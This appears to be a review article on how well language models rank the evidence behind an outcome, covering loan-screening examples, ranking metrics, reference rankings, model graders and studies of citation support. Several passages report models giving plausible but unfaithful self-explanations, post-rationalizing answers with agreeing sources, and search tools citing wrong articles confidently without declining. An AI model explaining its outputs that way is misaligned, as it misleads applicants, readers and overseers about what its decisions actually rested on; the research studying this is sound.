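# Evidence-Ranked Explanation in Language Models: How Well Models Say Which Evidence Accounts for an Outcome

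## What an evidence-ranked explanation is

An evidence-ranked explanation names the evidence that accounts for an outcome and ranks each piece by how much it matters. The outcome may be the truth of a claim, a decision, a fault in a machine or an event such as a fall in a share price. An evidence item is a piece of evidence that the explanation can cite and rank, such as a sentence, a document, a field on a form or a line in a log. People have long expected such explanations from doctors and accident investigators, and US law specifies their form for credit scores. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, a person who asks a credit bureau for a credit score also receives the "key factors" that lowered it, normally four at most, "in the order of their importance".

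Large language models now write such lists on request. These are the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini: programs that developers train on huge amounts of text, and that answer by producing more text. Suppose a lender uses one to screen loan applications. The model rejects an applicant and gives three reasons, in this order:

1. Her card balances stand at 91% of her credit limits.
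2. She has held her job for only seven months.
3. Her debts are large for her income.

Whether the list is correct depends on which of at least three things the reader wants to know.

### Three questions about one list

A reader may want to know whether the rejection was reasonable, that is, whether high balances, a new job and heavy debts are good grounds for expecting that this applicant will not repay. We call this relation between evidence and a claim *support*. Support does not depend on the model, so a loan officer could judge it from the application and the lender's past repayment records.

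Or the reader may want to know which evidence the model's output depended on. An output has *dependence* on an evidence item if changing or removing that item would have changed the output. Suppose the lender resubmits the application several times, changing one field each time. The model still rejects it when the balances fall to 30% of the limits, when the job tenure rises to ten years, and when the debts shrink. It no longer rejects it when home ownership changes from "rent" to "mortgage". The model's three reasons may still be good ones, but the rejection did not depend on any one of them alone.

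The applicant may instead be asking how she got into this position. Suppose her old employer closed its plant last year, and she lived on her credit cards for three months before finding new work. The closure caused both her high balances and her short tenure, but it does not appear on the form.

| Evidence item | Good grounds to expect default? | Would changing it have changed the output? | Did it cause her difficulties? |
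|---|---|---|---|
| Balances at 91% of limits | Yes | No | No, they are a result |
| Seven months in the job | Some | No | No, it is a result |
| Debts large for her income | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Renting her home | Little | Yes | No |
| Plant closure | Some | No, the model never received it | Yes |

So the model's list does well on support but badly on dependence and cause. A list headed by "rents her home" would be right about dependence but weak on support. If the plant closure came first, the list would be right about the cause, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about how the lender's model treats people like her.

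Philosophers made a similar distinction long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* begins by distinguishing normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person acting and which she takes to justify the action. Support is close to a normative reason, but dependence is only loosely related to a motivating reason, because a model's output can depend on a detail, such as the wording of a prompt, that nobody would call a justification.

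US regulators require lenders to explain a credit denial by the factors the decision depended on. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on denial notices, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a reason for the denial, the lender must state it, even if the applicant can't see how it bears on creditworthiness. The Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and narrowed the wider rule in 2026, but left the notice requirement in place (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

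People easily confuse dependence with cause, since they use the word "because" for both. A counterfactual explanation describes dependence by telling someone what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that such explanations describe only the decision-maker's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality".

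Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast two people who might want an explanation. A rejected applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model, so fields that the model ignores should get no weight. A cancer biologist who trains a model on gene activity, to learn which genes govern the response to a drug, has no interest in that model as such. She is after a mechanism in the patients, and a different model that fitted the data equally well would serve her just as well. Her explanation should be true to the data. (Even that falls short of a cause, since genes that merely vary together will share the credit.)

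The difference matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine a lender whose model looks at income and length of employment. The lender tells an applicant, correctly, that a higher income would have got her the loan. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero and the model may reject her again. If she waits for a raise in her current job, her length of employment also increases, so she needs a smaller raise than the lender told her. The advice was accurate about the model but wrongly assumed that her income could change while her length of employment stayed the same.

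### What the model receives

A language model can judge an applicant only from the text it receives (many current models also accept images) and from patterns it absorbed in training. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt template. It opens with an instruction to predict whether the borrower will repay. It then lists the details of the application, such as loan amount, interest rate, annual income and home ownership, with one field name and value per line. It ends with a request for a probability between 0 and 1 and a brief explanation.

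The explanation is the same kind of output as the decision, and no separate mechanism inside the model reports what the probability depended on. In this template the probability also comes before the explanation, so the verdict is already in the model's context when it writes its reasons. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treat a *self-explanation*, the model's own statement of what led to its output, as a claim that still needs to be checked.

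The evidence often comes from outside the user's message. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system finds documents in a collection that seem relevant to the question and inserts them into the model's input. The model then writes its answer and cites the documents, usually by number. A lender could use its own lending policy as the collection for its screening model, which might then cite the paragraph that caps card balances.

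RAG gives the reader a source to check, but it does not guarantee that the source produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and receives a document naming Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The document supports the answer, but almost any language model could have answered "Berlin" without it. If the model had done that and then cited a document that agreed, the reader would see the same output. The reader can check whether the document supports the answer by reading it, but finding out whether the answer depended on the document takes an experiment on the model.

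### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces a person, and *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the output depended on. The loan model's list is highly plausible, because an experienced credit officer would have written the same one, but it is unfaithful if the output depended on renting.

An explanation can also be faithful but unsatisfying. The loan records that AlMarri and colleagues used include a field called "initial listing status", which takes the value "f" or "w". If a model rejected an application because of that letter, the faithful explanation would be "your initial listing status was w", which would satisfy no applicant. Training a model to please its readers would favor explanations about card balances instead.

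Plausibility also differs from support, although both concern the reader. Evidence supports an outcome if it gives good grounds for it, and people can misjudge whether it does. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up case of comment moderation. A model removes an enthusiastic comment about a restaurant's barbecue that uses a mild swear word as the adjective. Asked why, the model replies in its own words that the comment contains a certain rude word, which is a personal attack. That explanation sounds plausible. If the model has to quote its evidence instead, it quotes the sentence about barbecue, and the mistake is obvious. This is much of the reason to prefer explanations that point to evidence items over explanations that paraphrase them.

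Consistency does not help much either. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) observe in *Necessary or Sufficient?* that a model may return the same ranking every time even though its output depends more strongly on something else.

### Why a ranking is harder than a list

AlMarri and colleagues' loan records have 21 fields after cleaning. A model can name three relevant reasons by judging each field on its own, but to name the top three, it has to compare them with each other and with the 18 it leaves out. This comparison is a bigger part of the difficulty than the size of the search, although there are 1,330 ways to choose three fields and 7,980 ways to choose three and put them in order.

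A model can therefore pick the right three pieces of evidence but order them badly, or order its three perfectly but leave out a fourth that mattered more than any of them. Anyone who scores a ranking has to decide how heavily to penalize each mistake.

Comparison also needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors in a credit model. Late payments raise the applicant's risk score by 3 points, and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and high card balances together raise it by 4, but neither raises it alone. Which two reasons the notice should name can depend on the scale used to compare these effects.

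One established method shares out joint effects equally, so history and balances get 2 points each:

$$\text{late payments } 3 \;>\; \text{inquiries } 2.5 \;>\; \text{history } 2 = \text{balances } 2$$

The notice names late payments and inquiries. Now rank the factors by how far the score would fall if the applicant put right that factor alone. Fixing either the history or the balances removes the whole joint effect:

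$$\text{history } 4 = \text{balances } 4 \;>\; \text{late payments } 3 \;>\; \text{inquiries } 2.5$$

The two notices share no reasons, and neither contains an arithmetic error. If the balance on file were a clerical mistake, only the second ranking would prompt the applicant to look for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bare list of reasons is ambiguous. It could mean that the model's output would change without these items, or that these items alone would be enough to produce it. Before calling a ranking wrong, someone has to specify the *reference ranking*, the order that counts as correct, and say which question it answers.

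The value of a piece of evidence for a claim depends on what the reader has already seen, which complicates ranking. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) use the example of a claim that the album "Telos" is by a band formed in New York City. One sentence identifies the band as Forevermore, and another says Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. The two sentences refute the claim only when combined. A third sentence repeats that the album is by Forevermore. It is as relevant as the first sentence but adds nothing for a reader who has seen that one. A good ranking therefore puts the Indianapolis sentence ahead of the repetition, but a system that scores each sentence separately cannot account for this redundancy.

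In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between reproducing a computed ranking of factors that is already in the prompt and working out the ranking without one. A model that copies the ranking correctly is useful to a bank that wants readable letters, but copying is not evidence that the model can tell which factors mattered.

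### The view that models are weak at this

Many researchers hold that language models are much better at answering questions than at showing what their answers are based on. *CiteVQA* (2026), which tests whether models can point to the place in a document that holds their answer, supports a strong version of this view. It reports a "pervasive gap" between correct answers and correctly attributed ones in all 20 models it covers. The view that such explanation is a persistent weak point combines three claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

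The claim that **models explain less accurately than they answer** would be weakened if models were at least as accurate on the evidence as on the answers over the same cases. A raw difference in percentages is only weak support for the claim. Guessing between "approve" and "reject" is right half the time, while guessing an ordered top three from 21 fields is right once in 7,980 tries, so even a system with equal skill at both tasks would show a large gap. Better evidence would come from cases where the model answers correctly but cites the wrong evidence, or from a comparison with how people do on the same two tasks. If the reference ranking is disputable, low scores may also reflect problems with the ranking more than with the model. The claim may also hold for only some of the three questions, since a model could be excellent at finding supporting evidence but poor at reporting what its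 own output depended on.

**The gap exists in every model family.** A family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen or DeepSeek. A single family without the gap would refute this claim, but one good score on one benchmark would be weak evidence that a family lacks it. Stronger evidence would be a family that shows no gap across several tasks when researchers test it with the same prompts and scoring as other families. Studies that test only one or two families cannot establish the claim.

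**The gap persists as models improve.** Evidence against this claim would be a gap that narrows on a fixed test from one model generation to the next, or that closes when the same model has more time to reason. Better explanations alone would not count against it, because answers may improve just as fast and leave the gap unchanged. A single old measurement cannot show that the gap persists. For example, Elbakian and Carton (2025) studied GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced several times.

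## How a ranked explanation is scored

Researchers score a model's ranked explanation by comparing it with a reference ranking. Suppose the reference order is a, b, c, where a matters most, and the model answers b, a, d. The model included two of the three correct items but reversed their order, and it ranked an item third that isn't in the reference. Its score can be 0.82, 0 or −1, depending on the metric.

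### The metrics

Precision at k and recall at k ignore order. Precision is the share of the model's first k items that belong to the reference. Recall is the share of the reference items that appear among the model's first k. If $M_k$ is the set of the model's first k items and $R$ is the set of reference items, then

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|M_k \cap R|}{k} \qquad \text{recall at } k = \frac{|M_k \cap R|}{|R|}$$

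Precision and recall are both 2/3 here because both lists have three items. They differ when the lists have different lengths. For example, a model that names ten items, including all three correct ones, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3.

Top-1 accuracy measures only whether the first-ranked item is correct. The model ranked b first, so it scores 0, as it would have if it had ranked d first. This metric suits a repair crew that has time to open only one machine.

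Reciprocal rank, a more lenient measure, is 1 divided by the position of the top reference item in the model's list, so a, in second place, earns 1/2. It ignores b and c. Researchers adapt it for cases where one item is not enough. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives full marks for either order when a computer failure has two root causes, while Alt and colleagues count how far down the list a person must read before the evidence suffices (the minimal sufficient rank).

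Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives partial credit for everything. Each item has a gain $g$, which says how much it matters, and the metric discounts that gain the further down the list the item appears:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG of the model's order}}{\text{DCG of the reference order}}$$

With gains of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, and 0 for d, the example gives

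$$\frac{2/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2}{3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2} = \frac{3.89}{4.76} \approx 0.82$$

The researcher chooses the gains. If a is worth 10 instead of 3, the same answer scores 0.71.

Spearman correlation measures only order. It takes the $n$ items that both lists rank, and the difference $d_j$ between the two ranks of each item:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The two lists share a and b, in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1. It does not reflect the missing c or the extra d. With three untied items, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a single case provides very little information. Different patterns of error can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that always swaps two neighbors, or from one that ranks the items perfectly three times out of four and reverses them the fourth time.

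Rank-biased overlap (RBO) handles lists that share only some of their items, which, as Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, point out, the standard correlations cannot do. At each depth $d$ it takes the agreement $A_d$, the share of items that the two lists have in common down to that depth. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink further down:

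$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the top ranks. In the example, the agreement is 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and 2/3 at depth three. The formula is defined for infinite lists, so scoring a three-item list requires a rule for the ranks after the third. Leaving them out of the sum gives what *Don't Measure Once* (2026) calls a conservative lower bound. With $p = 0.9$ this bound is 0.14, and a perfect three-item list would score only 0.27. Researchers usually report an extrapolated score, which here assumes that agreement stays at 2/3 beyond rank three. The extrapolated score is 0.63 with $p = 0.9$ and 0.42 with $p = 0.5$.

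"Explanation accuracy" therefore means little without a named metric, because this model scores 82% on one metric but ranks evidence backwards according to another.

Scoring first requires deciding when two items count as the same, a rule that papers often leave to an appendix. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that a program selects with passages that people marked, and accepts a match if the overlap covers at least half of the shorter passage. Wording causes a similar problem. Pawar and colleagues asked several models twice for the three factors behind their choice of a financial advisor. When the models could phrase the factors freely, 93% of the three positions changed between queries. Only 24% changed when the models had to pick from a fixed list of names, so much of the apparent instability was paraphrase.

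### Where the reference ranking comes from

A reference can be true to the data or true to the model, a distinction *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also stresses. No single source of references is good for both.

**Human annotators** mark the evidence that supports an answer. Cheng and colleagues use seven such datasets, with 3,279 questions, and say they want evidence relevant to the question, regardless of what the model relied on. Annotators miss good evidence in some documents, and a model that cites it loses points. When several people annotate the same text, researchers also have to merge their marks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compares keeping every word that any annotator marked with keeping only the words that all of them marked. The first method includes disputed words, and the second drops words that may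 carry part of the meaning.

Human marks are a poor reference for judging which evidence a model's prediction depended on. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that such a reference stays the same whichever model made the prediction. If a lender's model rejected people because they rent, but the human marks didn't include renting, an explanation that correctly listed it would score lower for doing so.

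With **planted causes**, an experimenter knows what was broken but not whether the damage affected the outcome. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, planted faults in five retrieval-augmented systems while they were running. Two language models then looked for faulty stages without knowing where, or whether, anyone had interfered, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 runs. The graders may have missed some, but later stages had often compensated for the damage. For example, a planted fault might push the key passage down the list of search results, but leave it high enough to reach the model that writes the answer. In such a run, an explanation that names the planted fault as the cause matches the label but is wrong about what happened.

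The fault may also leave no trace in the data. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published failure cases, mostly with planted faults, and kept 348. They dropped 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault. Conversely, planting a fault can leave too much of a trace, so *CatchBench* (2026) requires that a program looking only for signs of planting be unable to win. Bi and colleagues deleted the log lines of the fault-planting tools for the same reason.

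**Reconstruction after the event**, the method accident investigators use, is vulnerable to hindsight because a fact can look decisive once the outcome is known. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes an agent that receives the official cause of a failure and works backwards to a chain of evidence. If the agent succeeds, the evidence was there, but someone who didn't know the cause might have had no way to recognize it. Key-event recall, the share of events on a retrospective list that a model names, has the same weakness.

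*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) reduces the problem by withholding the diagnosis. GPT-5.5 read a complete patient case, then chose the most useful facts and ranked them. The first three facts led to the right diagnosis in 73.5% of 181 cases, so the ranking clearly contains some useful diagnostic information. Ling still declines to call the ranking formally optimal, and a different order might have done better.

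**Interventions on the model** are the natural reference for dependence. The experimenter changes one evidence item at a time and records how often the output changes. This requires no human opinion, but the result depends on the edit. Pawar and colleagues had models rate the risk of prompts that contained several suspicious segments. Replacing the segment a model cited first with one from a contrasting risk category changed the rating 71% of the time. Replacing it with a different segment from the same category changed the rating 31% of the time, about as often as replacing the segment cited second (33%) or third (31%). The same-category edit therefore gave almost no order against which to score the model's ranking. They also ran each edit only three times, so a segment's score is normally 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and ties are likely.

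Deleting an item instead of replacing it can make the item seem more or less important to the model than it was. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that the gap can leave an input unlike anything in the model's training, so the output may change just because the input looks strange. If two sentences say the same thing, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the model relied on what they say. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common criteria for summarizing such experiments can favor opposite explanations of the same output.

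### Chance as a floor, agreement as a ceiling

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest is the average score of a random list, which depends on the number of candidates. The table shows the scores of the answer b, a, d beside the average for three items drawn at random.

| Metric | Answer b, a, d | Random, 4 candidates | Random, 21 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
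| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reciprocal rank of a | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| NDCG (gains 3, 2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RBO (extrapolated, p = 0.9) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Spearman on shared items | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A precision of 2/3 is the worst possible result if a, b, c and d are the only candidates, but it is very good if the model chose from 21 fields, as in the loan records of the previous section.

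Random guessing can beat models on recall in published results too. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on classifying the evidence in genetics papers, with five tries each. At the coarsest level, which has only two classes, harmful and benign, random guessing had a recall of 98% and the models had 84% to 90%. The models had higher precision, at 74% to 86% compared with 52% for guessing. At the finest level of detail, guessing had a recall of 18% and the best model reached 52%.

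Chance is often too weak a baseline. In Bi and colleagues' 90 failure cases, a random ranking puts the right component first 5.5% of the time, and a statistical rule that looks for unusual measurements does so 38.9% of the time. A language model that scored 35% would be more than six times better than chance but still worse than a rule that requires no understanding of the failure.

A model that explains well can still score at chance if the evidence it needs is missing. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removed the record of an AI agent's decisions from its logs and asked five models, including GPT-5.5, which of nine components had failed. Accuracy was 11.1%, the same as guessing. With full logs, four of the five models located faults well, so the missing record explains the low score.

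At the other end, it is hard to ask a model to agree with a reference more than careful people agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In *UniCoRn* (2026), two annotators rated how relevant highlighted passages were to a query. They gave the same rating 81.0% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same label. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), two people disagreed on only 1 of 30 statements, but kappa was 0 because one of them had accepted all 30.

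Agreement between annotators varies a lot with the task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) measures agreement on which words justify a label, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Alpha is 0.84 for the sentiment of a sentence, 0.64 for its grammar and 0.46 for hate speech. The first two figures are probably too high, because those annotators checked words that a language model had already proposed. Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people highlighted the text behind a given explanation, and their highlights overlapped by 0.889 (the text both marked divided by the text either marked). Their overlap with the original dataset's highlights was only 0.659 and 0.712.

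All of these figures measure agreement on which evidence counts. Agreement on its order is probably lower, because people who choose the same evidence can still rank it differently. A model can also exceed the ceiling set by human agreement if the reference averages several people's judgments, since it can match that average better than any one of them does.

### Language models as graders

Many explanations are paragraphs, which the formulas above cannot score directly. Researchers often ask another language model to grade them, giving it the explanation, a set of criteria and sometimes an expert's explanation.

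*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) breaks the grade into yes-or-no questions. Among other things, an explanation must state a choice and a reason, and it must be coherent and concise. To pass as a justification, it must also offer plausible evidence. The rubric leaves out faithfulness to the model's inner workings so that it works for any task. An explanation with a top grade is therefore plausible but may still be unfaithful.

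Model graders do best on narrow questions about evidence. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a person reviewed a model grader's verdicts on individual pieces of evidence and agreed with 91.2% in one set and 88.4% in another. The person saw the verdicts first, which probably raised those numbers. The person's independent scores for whole answers had a correlation of 0.78 with a Qwen grader's scores, slightly above the 0.74 between two model graders. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares three model graders with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models and the people were close on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but the models passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, compared with 58% for the people.

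Graders can also be too strict. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people had accepted. Weaker models do worse as graders. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), Gemma, Llama and Mixtral models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert, though the sample of 30 documents was too small to support firm conclusions.

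*BenGER* (2026), which covers legal reasoning in German, reports a more worrying result. On average, the model grader was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' mean, although the reviewers themselves typically differed by 23.9 points. But a close average does not show that a grader could replace an individual reviewer. On a stricter test of that, against a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by models, which are the kind of text that studies of how well models explain need to grade.

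Graders can also agree without good reason. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam essay that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave it a 1 did so because the essay never cited the decisive provision. Claude noticed the same omission but deducted much less for it. Recall and NDCG differ in how much they penalize a missing key item, and the models' agreement does not show which penalty is right.

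Style may also sway model graders. Queen and colleagues used a model to check whether another model's explanation matched an expert's. The grader's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at best 0.744 against a manual review. GPT-4o's match rate rose from 49% to 70% when it saw 30 expert explanations before writing its own. Queen and colleagues suspect that part of the gain came from imitating the experts' style.

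Graders tend to favor text that they wrote themselves, which also complicates comparisons between model families. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes this bias and a possible remedy, which is to use a panel of small graders from different families. In one earlier study, such a panel tracked human ratings better than a single large grader.

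## Whether cited evidence supports the claim

Support is the easiest of the three relations to check because a reader only has to open the cited source and compare it with the claim.

### Defining and scoring support

Researchers usually define support through Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. An annotator puts "according to this source" in front of a statement and decides whether she agrees with the resulting sentence. The source must support the whole statement, so a statement fails if the source describes the same event but gives a different year.

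Cited evidence can support a false claim. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives the example of a model that in August 2026 had to check whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's own site that supported the answer, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

The annotator also has to know what the statement means in context. For example, checking "She has held it for only seven months" requires knowing who "she" is and that "it" is a job. AIS calls this full meaning the "explicature". Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) note in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* that writing out the explicature takes a lot of resources, so most automatic methods compare the bare sentence with the source.

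Two scores summarize a whole answer:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{correct citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A reader can't confirm some claims when recall is low, and she ends up checking sources that don't help when precision is low. Both scores can be computed without a reference list of evidence, unlike the precision and recall in the previous section.

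Suppose the lender's screening model can cite both the application and the lending policy, and explains its rejection in two sentences: "Her card balances are above the policy's cap (A, B). She has also held her job for less than the required year (C)." Source A is the application, which lists balances at 91% of her limits. Source B is a policy paragraph that caps balances at 80%, and source C is another that requires six months in the job.

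Recall is 1/2 because A and B together support the sentence about balances, but C contradicts the sentence about her job. The policy requires six months, and she has seven.

Precision depends on how the scorer treats evidence that works only in combination. *Cite Before You Speak* (2025), which concerns shopping assistants, counts a citation as correct only if that source alone is enough to support the sentence. Here the sentence needs the balance from A and the cap from B, so neither source is enough alone and precision is 0. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) scores precision by relevance. All three sources are on topic, so precision could be as high as 1. A rule that credits each source that a supported sentence needs would credit A and B, for a precision of 2/3.

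Even perfect scores don't show that the model used the sources, since it may have chosen its answer first and then added sources that agree with it (post-rationalization).

### How automatic graders decide

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, cite an estimate that checking citations by hand costs about a dollar per example. Studies with thousands of citations therefore use automatic graders, mainly entailment models and language models. An entailment model is trained to classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The researcher enters the source and the statement, and counts "follows" as support. A language model used as a grader, as in the previous section, can also be given the rest of the answer. Xing and colleagues found that language models agreed with human annotators much better than did entailment models, which were given each sentence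 without its context.

*AttributionBench* was an early attempt to measure how good these graders are. Li and colleagues merged seven datasets and balanced them so that half the claims had support. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task scored 78% on data like its training data and 82% on other datasets. GPT-4 without such training scored 73% and 79%, even when it reasoned step by step. On questions written by experts in fields such as medicine and law, no grader scored above 62%.

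Li and colleagues then examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In about two-thirds, the model had missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or had failed to make an inference that people make easily. Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page and the model had seen only an excerpt, so those errors were due more to the test's design than to the model's grading.

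Later studies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but details remain the main difficulty. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a long report on 25 topics. For example, one sentence calls the Taylor series a finite sum but cites a relevant page of a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Eight graders from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.75 when judging whether citations supported their claims. Only 18.4% of the citations did, so a grader that accepted everything would have scored 0.31. The differences between the eight graders were within the margin of error, and cheap models did about as well as expensive ones.

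Legal citations show the same pattern. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models caught nearly all the easy errors. When the citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong place in it, they caught 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in lawyers' briefs. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's rate on the briefs from 64.0% to 82.0%. Indirect evidence is also hard to classify. In *PlantMarkerBench* (Dip, Li and Zhang, 2026), models labeled sentences about which genes mark which types of plant cell. For one species, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.75 on sentences that report a gene's expression directly, but 0.36 on indirect evidence.

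Model graders come fairly close to people on ordinary material. In *CiteEval* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of citations correlated at 0.73 with human ratings. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5 mini grader with human labels for 50 sentences, using six labels, four of them for kinds of error. The grader's kappa against the agreed human label was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people. Adding more graders is at best a partial remedy. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote only averages the graders' different thresholds and gives no evidence of where the right threshold lies.

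The grader could therefore account for a difference of a few points between two models in the studies below, but probably not for a difference of 30 points, which can still come from the scoring rules.

### Explanations of fact-checks

Xing and colleagues tested explanations directly, using 100 political claims with known verdicts and numbered passages of evidence. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote an explanation of every verdict, citing the passages.

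The researchers then deleted the citations to one passage and asked people to find the sentences that should cite it. If a citation is accurate, readers should be able to put it back where it was. GPT-4's explanations had the highest F1, at 0.74 when GPT-4 picked the evidence and 0.63 when people picked it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.53 and Llama 2 0.49.

People restored citations to only one passage per explanation, so Xing and colleagues had language models do the same for every passage. By GPT-4's grading, 31% of its own explanations had accurate citations throughout when people had picked the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had picked it. Part of that drop may come from the instruction to use all the evidence, because GPT-4 picked about five passages per claim and people picked three, which left more to fit into each explanation.

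The 31% also depends heavily on the grader. For the same explanations, Mistral's grading gave 19% and GPT-3.5's gave 66%. The ranking of the three models that wrote the explanations is more reliable, since GPT-4 came first under all six graders when people had picked the evidence. All three models date from 2023.

### Search engines and research agents

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on a related skill, finding where a passage came from. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. Columbia Journalism Review published the results that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

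The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signaled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

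This is weak evidence about whether cited sources support the claims, because a syndicated copy of an article contains the same words even though a link to it credits the wrong publisher. The researchers also used only excerpts that Google found in its first three results, so the test can't show how far the tools lag behind ordinary search in general.

A study from the same year by Wu and colleagues measured support directly. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that the cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The failure rate is much higher for whole responses partly because each response contains many statements. If each statement independently has a 70% chance of support, a response with five statements has only a 17% chance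 of full support.

#### Model families in 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models in May 2026. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program paired each claim with its link, and a language model judged whether the linked page supported the claim. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 24% of the time for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

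Newer model versions did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below GPT-5.2 at 59%. But Claude Sonnet improved from 52% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6.
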